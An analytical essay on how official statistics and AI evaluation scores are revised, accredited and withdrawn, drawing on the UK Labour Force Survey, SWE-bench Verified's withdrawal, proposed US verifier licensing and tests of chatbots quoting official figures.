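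Arena explained both changes clearly and promised to recalculate old scores. But it kept the name Steerability, so someone comparing a score from early September with one from October could easily miss that they measure different things. A less helpful entry from July records that Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards now use only votes from 1 July onwards. It gives no reason, so readers can't tell whether the earlier votes were faulty or the model had changed.

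Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into one index, numbers each version of the index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1. In September, the model scored 51 on version 4.3 because the tests had changed. Readers who see the version numbers can avoid the mistake of thinking that the model got worse, but readers of a news story that omits them could easily make it.

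One of the index's tests rates models by comparing their work, so a model's rating can change when new models enter, a problem that official statistics rarely have. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the index also freezes this rating when a model joins. This keeps the score stable, but it preserves any chance error in the first measurement.

### A revision policy for AI scores

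An evaluator can decide how to treat most changes by checking whether the measured quantity is the same. If it is, the new number revises the old one. If not, the new number belongs to a new series and the old one should stay.

| What happened | Treatment | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| More human checks arrive, as announced | Planned revision | The new score on the promised date, with the size and cause of the change |
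| Someone finds a scoring bug | Correction | An immediate warning, then the wrong and corrected scores together |
| A new AI judge estimates the same expert verdict | Change of method | Advance notice, and both judges' results on the same outputs |
| The questions or the definition change | New series | A new version number, and results for several models on both versions |
| The developer changes the model | New series | A separate score for the new model version |

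For example, the 2 June version of Larch 3, an invented model, scored a provisional 88.0% for safe medical replies, and the evaluator had announced 200 more checks by doctors. If all 600 checks show that the AI judge passed a net 21 replies too many, or 3.5%, the evaluator makes a planned revision to 87.5%, which is the judge's original 91.0% minus 3.5 points.

Suppose the developer updates Larch 3 in October and the new version scores 90%. The earlier score of 87.5% is still the best estimate for the June version, so the new score isn't a revision. If the evaluator replaced 87.5% with 90%, a hospital still using the June version would see a score for a model it doesn't have. To catch unannounced updates, an evaluator can regularly repeat a fixed set of questions, as the ONS plans to do with Survey Assist. If the results change by more than chance would explain, the evaluator can start a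 new series.

A single conversion factor can't always join an old and a new series of evaluation results, though statistical offices sometimes use one. METR's new tasks multiplied GPT-5's horizon by 1.55 and the older GPT-4's by 0.42, so no one factor would have worked for both. The evaluator has to run the same models on both versions of the test, and should do so before developers withdraw the models. If only the scoring has changed, the evaluator can rescore stored outputs instead.

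The policy should also set a deadline for corrections, specify who decides on them, and require that every developer get the same notice. It could allow some scores to be labeled "provisional." In 2025 Arena planned to use that label when a developer had tested more than ten models before release, and to remove it once 2,000 new votes had come in.

### When revisions look like manipulation

An office that openly revises its figures gives critics a list of the changes. The IMF accepts that repeated revisions can make statistics look less trustworthy, but argues that delaying revisions is worse, because later revisions may be larger and the public may find out that the office knowingly published outdated figures.

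The best defence is to set the rules before anyone knows which way the figures will move. BLS had scheduled its August 2025 release in advance and had long revised each month's figures twice. The commissioner still lost her job, but because BLS had also published its earlier estimates, outsiders could trace the downward revision of 258,000 jobs without relying on either side's account.

Corrections are harder to defend because nobody can schedule them, and even honest ones can create a bias. Suppose bugs have made ten AI scores 2 points too low and another ten 2 points too high. Developers notice and report eight of the low scores. They have little reason to complain about the high scores, and the evaluator finds only two of them. All ten corrections are right, and they raise the corrected scores by 1.2 points on average. But the errors across the 20 scores canceled out before the corrections,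 and now the scores are 0.6 points too high on average.

An evaluator can guard against this by checking a random sample of its scores for errors, whether or not anyone has complained. It should also publish the mean revision from its corrections. If the mean revision is well above zero, the evaluator may be finding mainly the mistakes that developers want it to find.

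## Awarding, suspending and withdrawing a certificate

A producer that corrects its mistakes openly is being honest about them, but its figures may no longer deserve a certificate. The producer has an interest in keeping the certificate, so someone else has to decide. In the UK, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) makes that decision.

### How a UK statistic gains and loses its badge

OSR acts for the UK Statistics Authority, the public body with the legal power to accredit official statistics. OSR assesses a set of statistics against the Code of Practice, and a committee of the Authority's board usually approves the judgement. If the statistics comply, the producer puts the badge on its releases.

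Statistics without the badge carry the written label "official statistics in development" if the producer is still testing or improving them, and "official statistics" otherwise. A producer that loses accreditation has to use one of these labels, so "official statistics" can describe figures that OSR has never assessed as well as figures that did not meet its standards.

Guidance from the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) sets out how it removes accreditation. When statisticians in a ministry find a fault in an accredited series, they tell their head of profession, the senior statistician responsible for standards there, who decides whether the fault is serious enough to report to OSR. An OSR team then gathers evidence, and OSR's director general decides whether to remove accreditation. The head of profession writes formally to ask for removal only after this decision. OSR publishes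 the letter with its reply, so it appears to be responding to a request when it has already decided. When OSR finds the fault itself, it goes straight to gathering evidence.

OSR suspends accreditation if it thinks the producer can fix the fault within 12 months, and cancels it otherwise. After a suspension, OSR lists what the producer has to do and meets the producer again when the 12 months are up. If the work seems complete, OSR reassesses the statistics and either restores accreditation or cancels it. It can allow more time if little work remains. After a cancellation, the producer has no deadline and has to ask for a new assessment to regain accreditation.

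A producer can ask the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) to remove the badge but can't remove it itself, even if its concerns are valid. Otherwise, a ministry embarrassed by rising poverty could discredit its own poverty figures by dropping the badge. Producers must also report any material problem without delay, under a duty of candour described in OSR's *Relationship with the rest of the Authority*.

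Producers keep their badge after most lapses. OSR worries most about cases where the badge would give users misplaced confidence. In September 2024 it cancelled the accreditation of the 2021 census figures on gender identity in England and Wales, because of uncertainty about how people had answered the question. In February 2026 it suspended the accreditation of Scotland's breast cancer screening statistics, because of data problems that affected everything published since 2015/16, about ten years before the suspension.

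### Peer reviews and certified processes

European countries use peer reviews to assess whole institutions. A team drawn largely from outside the country's statistical office examines how well the office and other producers follow the European code, and recommends improvements. The UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems* dates the first round to 2006–2008 and the second to 2013–2015, with a third planned for 2021–2023. African countries have adopted a similar programme.

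A peer review can examine matters that no single statistical series reveals, such as whether a minister can dismiss the chief statistician. But a survey can fail in the years between rounds of review, and the first round did not stop Greece from reporting false deficit figures.

Some statistical offices, including those of Slovakia, Lithuania and the Philippines, have instead applied for certification under ISO 9001, a general standard for how an organisation manages quality. Specialist certification bodies award the certificates. Since the same standard has to suit both a statistical office and a furniture factory, the UN handbook warns that it almost certainly won't meet the detailed needs of a statistical process.

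Colombia has a scheme closer to the UK's. Its national statistical office, DANE, evaluates and certifies statistical processes at other public bodies, so readers learn more about a particular figure than they would from a review of the country's whole statistical system. But DANE also produces many of Colombia's most important statistics, so the certifier has its own figures to defend. The UK has separate offices for regulating and producing statistics, though both are under the same board.

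### The failure of the Labour Force Survey

The Labour Force Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate, was the hardest test of UK accreditation. Its response rate was nearly 48% a decade before 2023, according to a peer's remarks in Parallel Parliament's *Office for National Statistics* (2025). By July to September 2023 it had fallen to 12.7%, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026).

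*Treasury Committee takes aim at ONS on labour force data* (Brearley) reports that the ONS held back the estimates due in October 2023 because of doubts about their quality. An ONS witness later defended the delay to the UK Parliament, explaining that the figures would have been wrong and people would have acted on them. When OSR removed accreditation in November, the ONS had already stopped publication, so the removal confirmed a failure that users knew about and gave them no early warning.

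Many other figures also depended on the Labour Force Survey. The Annual Population Survey, for example, combines its answers with extra interviews to produce more detailed estimates. In 2024/25, OSR removed accreditation from 16 sets of statistics, 14 of them because of problems with these two surveys. The 14 covered health, well-being and country of birth as well as jobs, and came from the ONS, the Welsh and Scottish governments and several UK departments. A department's statistics could lose accreditation even if its own calculations were correct.

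The ONS brought back face-to-face interviews, offered people more money to take part, restored the larger sample, recruited interviewers and updated its weights. The response rate rose to 21.3% in January to March 2025, and by late 2025 it was close to its pre-pandemic level.

A higher response rate doesn't rule out nonresponse bias. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) describes early research that links survey answers to payroll tax records to find out who is missing. The ONS still recommends that users draw on administrative data to judge changes in employment. About half of the 18 experts surveyed in *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* (CfM-NIESR Survey, September 2026) had low or very low confidence in the labour market figures.

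The recovery was also fragile. In May and June 2026 an operational error left the survey short of telephone interviewers, and the ONS completed about 1,200 (19%) fewer follow-up interviews than in the preceding period.

On 11 August 2026 the ONS stopped trying to regain accreditation for these surveys. McKeown and Woolford (2026), in *Designation of Labour Force Survey and Annual Population Survey outputs*, told OSR that the priority was now accreditation for the Transformed Labour Force Survey, an online-first replacement. They also proposed to relabel figures that were "in development" as "official statistics" because their quality had improved. OSR's head replied in *Ed Humpherson to Liz McKeown and Jennet Woolford* that OSR would change the accreditation status of 20 sets of statistics from suspended to cancelled. Seven came from the ONS and 13 from other producers, on subjects including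 trade union membership, smoking and the Welsh language.

| Date | State of the survey | Status of the main labour market figures |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2023 | 12.7% response | Accredited |
| October 2023 | ONS holds back its estimates | Accredited |
| November 2023 | ONS begins repairs | Accreditation removed |
| January–March 2025 | 21.3% response | Suspended; "in development" |
| August 2026 | Response similar to before the pandemic | Cancelled; "official statistics" |

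The main figures had gone 33 months without accreditation, nearly three times the 12 months that a suspension is supposed to last. OSR's guidance allows an extension when little work remains, and otherwise OSR considers cancelling the accreditation. At the end of 2024 a lot of work remained, so OSR already had grounds to cancel.

When it finally did so, the result was confusing. The figures and their written label had improved, but their formal status had gone from suspended to cancelled. Humpherson explained that the decision did not reflect concerns about the quality of the statistics or the trustworthiness of their producers. Yet under OSR's guidance, cancellation is the response to faults that a producer can't fix within a year, and OSR had used the same word for the census figures on gender identity. Users have to read the letters to find out why a status was cancelled. A separate status,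 such as "lapsed at the producer's request", would have been clearer.

OSR left one ONS series, regional gross disposable household income, out of the 20. It measures what households in each area have left to spend or save after taxes and benefits, and the Annual Population Survey is only one of its several inputs. If the survey supplied a tenth of one region's total and overstated that part by 5%, the total would be only 0.5% too high, whereas an employment rate taken straight from the survey would have the full 5% error. It therefore made sense to let the ONS apply separately to have the income figures accredited again. But Humpherson's letter doesn't give the size of the survey's contribution, so outsiders can't check how OSR decided which series to leave out.

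A source can also be good enough for some figures but not others. New methods in a different survey, the Family Resources Survey, made poverty estimates more uncertain, especially below the UK level. Figures for Northern Ireland, Scotland and Wales lost accreditation in 2025/26. The Department for Work and Pensions argued that the UK-wide figures could stay accredited, and OSR plans to review the new methods.

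### Whether more removals are a good sign

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) suspended or cancelled four accreditations in 2023/24, 16 in 2024/25 and 23 in 2025/26. It calls the increase "in some ways an indication of the health of the statistical system", because it shows that producers and the regulator take the Code seriously. This is partly fair, since people would have little reason to trust accreditation if the regulator never withdrew it.

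The number of accreditations OSR removes in a year depends both on how many accredited statistics have serious faults and on how many of those faults it finds. If 40 sets have serious faults and OSR finds 10% of them and removes their accreditation, it makes four removals. A rise to 16 would be good news if OSR had found 40% of the same 40 sets, but alarming if it had found 10% of 160 faulty sets.

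The Labour Force Survey and the Annual Population Survey account for 14 of the removals in 2024/25 but only four of those in 2025/26, so removals for other reasons rose from two to 19. Of these 19, 13 involved problems of quality or method, five followed a change of producer, and OSR gives no cause for the other. A single bad survey therefore can't explain the latest increase, and OSR says it will look into whether the trend points to wider problems.

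If OSR were simply getting better at finding faults, the delay between a fault starting and the badge being removed should be getting shorter. In recent cases it has still been long. The Scottish screening problems went back about ten years, and the error in the ONS's producer prices had lasted more than four. OSR could publish this delay for every removal. It could also reassess a random sample of accredited statistics each year to estimate how many have unreported faults.

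A parliamentary inquiry gives more reason for concern. *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (2026), the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's summary of its September report, describes a toxic culture at senior levels of the ONS around the time the Labour Force Survey became unreliable. The MPs criticised the Authority's board and the Cabinet Office, the government department that oversees it, for failing to take appropriate action. The Authority's chair and the national statistician both stepped down during the inquiry.

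The response came on 20 November. The UK Statistics Authority agreed that culture had been a significant factor, and the Cabinet Office largely agreed with the MPs' assessment (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee findings in full*, 2026).

The ONS and its overseers had received plenty of warnings. In July 2025 Humpherson told the MPs that OSR had raised its concerns with the board's regulation committee, which urged OSR to press harder (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He thought the ONS had become so ambitious during the pandemic that it struggled to admit its growing problems until late 2023 or early 2024. When the chair of the MPs' committee suggested that somebody should have tracked whether the ONS acted on the warnings, Humpherson agreed that this was a fair challenge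 to OSR. He added that OSR had started setting specific deadlines in early 2023. In July 2024, for example, it gave the ONS 11 requirements for its new population estimates and three months to produce a plan.

At a later hearing in November 2025, Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's most senior official, said the problems had been "in plain sight for several years" (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)).

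OSR's reading is therefore right about the labels, which now warn users about many weak figures. It is much less convincing about the system that produces the figures, because the warnings did not stop the ONS's best-known household survey from failing.

### One board for the producer and the regulator

Humpherson raised his concerns with a committee of the same board that was responsible for the ONS. The ONS and the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) are both offices of the UK Statistics Authority, and OSR's *Statement on OSR's separation from ONS* explains how the Authority keeps them apart. OSR answers to a committee of four non-executive board members and OSR's director general. No ONS staff sit on the committee, and ONS executives have no say over OSR's budget. The director general reports to the Authority's chair, not to the national statistician.

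Still, the four non-executives also sit on the board that oversees the ONS and approves OSR's budget. When OSR removes a badge from ONS figures, it embarrasses an organisation that the same board is responsible for.

People who have examined the arrangement disagree about it. In 2019 a parliamentary committee found that the two roles conflicted and that the Authority was performing neither adequately (WiredGov). The MPs asked why OSR had never criticised the government for relying on the Retail Prices Index, an inflation measure with a known flaw. They recommended splitting the Authority in two and giving OSR separate premises in the meantime (Parallel Parliament's *Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2019)).

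An independent review by Denise Lievesley concluded instead that the two offices were independent enough in practice. The UK Statistics Authority (2024) welcomed this conclusion and said that changing the law was not a priority. In November 2025 Sam Carling, an MP on the committee, called it "bizarre" that one board oversees both offices.

The Labour Force Survey offers some support for Lievesley's view, because OSR removed accreditation from some of the ONS's most prominent figures and treated other producers the same way. But that decision was easy because the ONS had already withheld its own estimates. A harder test would be a case where the ONS insisted that a major series was sound and OSR disagreed. In November 2026 the government and the Authority committed to revisiting the ONS's leadership structure, which might lead to a separate regulator.

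### What an AI certificate should name

The designers of a certificate for AI evaluation results can avoid some of these problems from the start. The table shows what a certificate might contain for Larch 3, the invented model with a final score of 87.5% for safe medical replies.

| Entry | Certificate for Larch 3 |
|---|---|
| What it covers | The estimate that 87.5% of replies were safe, for the model version of 2 June 2026 |
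| Who awarded it | The certifier, the standard it applied, and any ties to the developer or evaluator |
| Valid uses | Judging replies to medical questions in English, but not in other languages |
| Shared inputs | The question set, version 1; the AI judge Alder 2, version of 9 May 2026 |
| Expiry | Six months after the award, unless the certifier renews it |
| Status | A link to a public register that shows whether the certificate is current, suspended, cancelled or lapsed, and why |

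The entry on valid uses is needed because, as with the poverty figures, one source can support some estimates better than others. A test with 2,000 questions may give a reliable overall score but a very unreliable score for the 40 questions about children.

Listing the shared inputs lets the certifier find every affected certificate as soon as a judge or a benchmark fails. Without the list, finding them can take a long time. OSR was still drawing attention to statistics affected by the Labour Force Survey in December 2024, 13 months after it removed the survey's own accreditation.

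UK accreditation stays in place until somebody acts to remove it. An expiry date matters because it ends a certificate that nobody renews. Six months would be a short term for a national survey's accreditation, but developers replace AI models far more often than statistical offices replace surveys.

### When to review it

Some events should trigger an immediate review, including a new version of the model or the judge, the discovery of a scoring bug, and a change in who runs the evaluation. The developer and the evaluator should both have a duty to report such events, like the duty of candour for UK producers of official statistics. Neither should be able to remove a certificate on its own, because a developer with that power could remove certificates from its poor results and keep them on its good ones.

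Gradual decline is easier to miss, so the certifier should set a numerical threshold in advance. Suppose OSR had last assessed the Labour Force Survey when its response rate was 48%, and had a rule to review any survey whose response rate fell by a quarter. It would have started a review at 36%, long before the rate reached 12.7%.

A threshold also has to allow for chance. In the first 400 checks of Larch 3, doctors disagreed with the AI judge on 20 replies, or 5%. Suppose they check 200 fresh replies every quarter, and the certifier starts a review if they disagree with the judge on 17 or more. If the rate of disagreement is still 5%, chance alone will lead to a review in about 2% of quarters. If the rate has doubled to 10%, the certifier will start a review in about 80% of quarters. Checking more replies would catch smaller changes but would take more of the doctors' time.

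### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, an AI benchmark, had a failure comparable to the Labour Force Survey's, and OpenAI abandoned it on 23 February 2026. The benchmark has 500 programming tasks, each based on an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after people had checked tasks from an older benchmark to try to remove faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) notes that it became a standard measure in announcements of leading models.

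OpenAI gave two reasons for withdrawing it. One was that many of the automatic tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) and found such faults in at least 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The other 362 tasks may have far fewer faults, since the audit concentrated on tasks that models often failed.

A model that failed the 82 faulty tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the leading models were already near the point where further gains would reveal little about their skill.

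The other reason was that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions during training. The two problems make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original solution can pass a faulty test that rejects other correct answers. A score of 90% might therefore have been less impressive than one of 80%.

The failure weakened every comparison between models that relied on the benchmark, just as the Labour Force Survey's problems weakened statistics in Wales and Scotland. But no regulator could make developers relabel their scores. OpenAI could only stop reporting its own scores and recommend another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, marks the old benchmark "Flawed" on its website. Anyone who quotes an old score elsewhere will still call the benchmark "Verified", because nobody can now remove that word from its name.

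OpenAI also had a greater conflict of interest than the UK Statistics Authority, because it had created the benchmark, competed on it and decided when to abandon it. A rival that had just taken the lead could reasonably question the timing. OpenAI was right to publish the audit's findings, because other researchers can examine the same tasks and judge whether the complaints are valid.

An index that averages several benchmarks resembles regional household income, because each source contributes only part of the total. But removing one source can still reverse a close result. Suppose model A averages 70.0 across ten equally weighted benchmarks and model B averages 69.2. If a benchmark on which A scored 80 and B scored 70 is later withdrawn, A's average falls to 68.9 and B's to 69.1, which puts B ahead. When a shared benchmark fails, a certifier should recalculate each affected result without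 it and suspend the certificates whose claims no longer hold.

### Licensing the certifiers

A certificate also depends on the organisation that awards it, and a proposed US law would require some of these organisations to be licensed. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft published in June, would apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Each company would have to hire at least one "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI, the US government's AI evaluator.

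IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that the verifiers would carry out audits twice a year and have some protection from lawsuits. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers could face a penalty of $1 million per violation. It also reports industry objections to the audits and to the data that developers would have to share. The two sponsors have since introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

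Accounts of the draft differ on what the verifiers would certify. Cybersecurity Dive describes audits of whether developers meet the transparency requirements. Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes assessments of whether a developer's safety framework reduces catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins University professor who helped devise the idea, compares it to a crash test of the product. A developer could publish every required report and still release a dangerous model, so it matters which of these the final law requires.

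Hadfield wants private verifiers because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a powerful model safe. She argues that a market for verification would attract the money and talent to find out, and that funding CAISI to run the tests would not work as well because the tests don't exist yet. To illustrate the present confusion, she cites a June 2026 government order that made Anthropic cut off access to its Fable 5 model days after launch. Anthropic disputed the danger and complained that the government had shown almost none of its evidence. Hadfield takes no side but argues that nobody neutral could settle the dispute. OSR publishes letters explaining each removal, and a similar rule here would at least put the reasons on record, even if security required some redactions.

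The proposal's weak point is that developers would hire their own verifiers. A developer might look for a more lenient one, whereas the ONS can't choose its regulator. If three verifiers each have a 10% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A developer that consulted all three and reported only the most favourable verdict would nearly triple its chance of getting a dangerous model approved. CAISI could prevent this by assigning the verifiers itself, or by making developers disclose every verifier they have approached.

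Legal protection could help an honest verifier that fears a lawsuit from a developer, but depending on its terms, it could also shelter a careless verifier. CAISI would then have to rely more on the threat of withdrawing the verifier's licence.

Withdrawing a licence would cast doubt on every model that the verifier had passed. CAISI would need to set a deadline for other verifiers to recheck those models, starting with the most dangerous. It might also hesitate to withdraw a licence because there are few qualified verifiers. Hadfield names only METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as examples of the strongest independent groups. When OSR removed the Labour Force Survey's badge, the ONS could go on publishing the figures under a lower-status label. By contrast, if the law requires developers to have a licensed verifier, suspending one of the few available could leave some developers unable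 to comply.

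## Certifying figures quoted by AI systems

A licensed verifier could test each new model from the largest developers, but nobody can inspect every figure that a chatbot quotes. People already use chatbots to find government information. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, by Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues, reports that US federal websites received 12 million referrals from ChatGPT in August 2025. A chatbot can turn even a correct official statistic into a wrong claim.

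### How a correct figure becomes a wrong claim

In June 2025 the data scientists Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of AI tools how much UK GDP had changed in each quarter of 1973. The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) lists the replies. Here are four of them, with the ONS's own figures:

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Probable fault |
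|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% | |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% | None |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% | Old vintage |
| Google's summary above its search results | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% | Wrong series |
| Llama, without web access | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% | No source |

ChatGPT was slightly wrong about the first two quarters and right about the others. The ONS appears to have revised exactly those two quarters after 2018, and a page with different figures was still online. ChatGPT may therefore have accurately copied outdated official figures. Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* reports that Nellis attributed most of the errors to search algorithms picking old web pages.

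Google's summary seems to have used the wrong series. The ONS's four quarterly changes compound to 3.7% over the year (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 = 1.037). That matches one of Google's two figures for the fourth quarter, so the summary probably gave growth since the same quarter of 1972, when the question was about growth since the previous quarter. Llama had no source and gave a different set of numbers in each of four runs.

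A chatbot can also get the period wrong. Mendoza and colleagues, a team in the US government, asked chatbots about PLACES, a set of local health estimates from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each release describes conditions two years earlier. When asked for a 2022 figure, the chatbots typically looked in the 2022 release instead of the 2024 one.

A chatbot can just as easily omit a figure's unit or caveats. For example, it could correctly report that the US lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026 but leave out the warning that such a small fall may be due to chance.

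### Tests of chatbots on official figures

The IMF's statisticians ran a larger test, which they describe in a paper by Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*. They asked ChatGPT for a table of growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The economics blog Conversable Economist gives the results, and names the product but not the version of the model:

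| How they made the request | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| In one conversation, with the document loaded | 5 | 14% |

Each table has 56 growth rates, covering seven countries over eight years. The percentages presumably count individual rates, because marking ten whole tables right or wrong could only produce multiples of 10%. Rates in the same table tend to be wrong together, for example when the model takes them all from an old issue. Five tables are therefore weak evidence that loading the document made ChatGPT less accurate. The main finding, that most of the figures were wrong, doesn't depend on that comparison.

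The Market Research Society tested many tools, but with only one question. In both its test and the IMF's, repeating a question often produced a different answer, and the wrong answers looked plausible. Tebrake and colleagues call such figures "dangerously 'reasonable'", because nothing about them prompts a user to check.

In July 2025 Mendoza and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on PLACES and on USAspending, a database of federal spending. The chatbots retrieved the right figure in 2.1% of attempts for PLACES and never for USAspending. Yet they correctly answered between 88% and 100% of questions about how the data were made. Someone who tests a chatbot by asking how a survey works could easily trust its numbers too much.

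Developers have since released much better models. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 95.6% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news. But in an Urban Institute test from early 2026, summarised by Giving Compass, models explained concepts in education and workforce data well but still struggled to retrieve specific figures. In tests by the company Vals AI on questions about US food benefits, Claude Fable 5 had a pass rate of 63% without web search and 68% with it. Search lowered the pass rate of a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 47% to 42%.

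None of these newer tests repeats the IMF's question. Current chatbots would probably score much higher than 34% on it, but good average accuracy is far from enough for a user who needs a whole table to be right. If each of the 56 rates had a 95% chance of being right and the errors were independent, only about 6% of tables would have no errors.

### StatGPT and the choice of series

StatGPT, the IMF's remedy, takes its figures from an official database rather than from the language model. The model translates the user's question into a query in the SDMX standard, software runs the query against the database, and the database returns the published value.

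A presentation by Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, contains a useful example. A generative AI tool had given a debt-to-GDP ratio of 117.1%. The *World Economic Outlook* had 123.256% for gross debt, which is everything a government owes, and 97.594% for net debt, which subtracts certain financial assets. Suppose someone asks StatGPT, "What was this country's government debt last year, as a share of GDP?" It would work roughly as follows:

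1. The system identifies the country and turns "last year" into a calendar year.
2. It searches the descriptions of the available series for "government debt" and finds both gross and net debt.
3. It chooses one series and checks that the database has a value for that year.
4. It writes and runs the query, and the database returns the value.

The system can't return 117.1%, because neither series has that value for the year. But if it chooses net debt when the user wanted gross debt, the answer will match the database exactly and still be 26 percentage points too low. Tebrake and colleagues promise the exact published figure "every time", but that doesn't guarantee that the system will choose the right series. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that when metadata are poor, a system may treat "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find.

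The European Central Bank (ECB) has measured how often this happens. In *Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB Data Portal*, Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype of a similar chatbot on 525 questions with correct answers written by experts. On questions within its scope, the prototype ranked the right dataset first 82% of the time, but the right series first only 55%. Once it had the right series, it always retrieved the right values.

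The prototype ranked the right series in its top five for 79% of questions. For about a quarter of all questions, the right series was in the top five but not first. A chatbot could show users the leading candidates, explain how they differ and ask which one they want. It also needs to recognise when no series answers the question. The prototype offered data for 31 of the roughly 80 questions it should have declined.

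Errors can also enter through the wording of the reply. In the Market Research Society's account of StatGPT, a language model writes the reply from the data the database returns. The model could still leave out the unit or the fact that a value is a forecast.

Mendoza and colleagues connected Claude Sonnet 4 to the two US databases through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools, and it retrieved 95% of figures correctly. Their earlier tests used other models, so the change of model may explain part of the gain. But when they pasted a database's response into the prompt, models picked out the right value nearly every time, which suggests that retrieval was the main obstacle. Naming the dataset in the prompt had not helped much. The Urban Institute also found that pointing models to the right sources and tools did not improve results.

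### Certifying the sentence, the link or the system

A certifier could check the sentence that a user reads, the link from that sentence to its source, or the system's overall error rate.

| What the certifier checks | Main cost | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence: an expert judges whether it is right | Expert time for every claim | This claim was correct and fairly worded when the expert checked it | Every other claim, and later revisions |
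| The link: software compares the claim with the source it cites | Setting up databases and software, then very little per claim | The number matches a particular published value | Whether that series answers the question |
| The system: experts check a random sample of its replies | Expert time for each version of the system | How often the system is wrong on questions like those in the sample | Whether the reply in front of the user is right |

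Checking sentences gives the strongest assurance but is far too slow for chatbots. If a chatbot made a million statistical claims a day and each took three minutes to check, the work would take more than 6,000 full-time staff. Checking sentences makes more sense for a government report or a news article, where many people will rely on the same few figures.

Software can check a link almost instantly, but only if it leads to one particular value. A link to a statistical office's home page gives a figure what Mendoza and colleagues call a "veneer of authority", because users see the official address and assume that the figure came from there, although the chatbot may have misread it or taken it from somewhere else. The check also can't detect errors in the source. A chatbot that accurately quoted Argentina's official inflation rate in the years after 2007 would have passed, even though the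 rate was unreliable.

Buyers can use the third option, an error rate, to judge whether a system is good enough to use. If experts check 1,000 randomly chosen replies and find 40 wrong, the error rate is 4%, plus or minus about 1.2 percentage points. The certificate should report refusals separately from wrong answers. On PLACES, ChatGPT gave wrong answers in 73% of retrieval attempts, while Gemini refused to answer in 63%. Neither was much use, but ChatGPT's users were more likely to be given a false figure.

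The questions in the sample must also resemble those people really ask. Petracca and colleagues drew theirs from sources such as search logs and helpline requests, which is better than inventing tidy ones. Experts must then agree on which answers are correct. America's DataHub, which has tested models on US federal data, recommends expert review of both the questions and the answers, and notes that a question may have more than one valid answer.

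The second and third options work best together. Suppose that of the 40 wrong replies, 25 contain a number that differs from the cited source and 15 accurately quote the wrong series. An automatic link check would stop the 25 before users saw them, leaving an error rate of about 1.5%. Software can't detect the other 15 from the link, so the experts should concentrate on whether the system chose the right series.

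### What a checkable citation must carry

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Employment in Marland rose by 2.5% in the year to June 2026." Marland is an invented country, and the name of its statistical office alone would not be enough to check the claim. The citation needs these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Series | Marland Statistical Office, Labour Force Survey: people in work aged 16 or over, seasonally adjusted, with the series code |
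| Period | June 2025 and June 2026 |
| Values and unit | 4,000 and 4,100, in thousands of people |
| Vintage | Release of 14 July 2026; the June 2026 value is provisional |
| Retrieval date | 20 July 2026 |
| Transformation | (4,100 − 4,000) / 4,000 = 2.5% |

Together, the vintage and the retrieval date show that the chatbot used the latest release available on 20 July. If it had retrieved May's release on that date, its figure would have been out of date.

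Suppose that in August the statistical office lowers its June 2026 figure to 4,060,000, which reduces growth over the year to 1.5%. The chatbot's claim was correct when written but is now out of date, and a certificate should distinguish that from a mistake. Whenever someone opens an old reply, software could compare the cited vintage with the latest one and add a note if the office has revised the figure.

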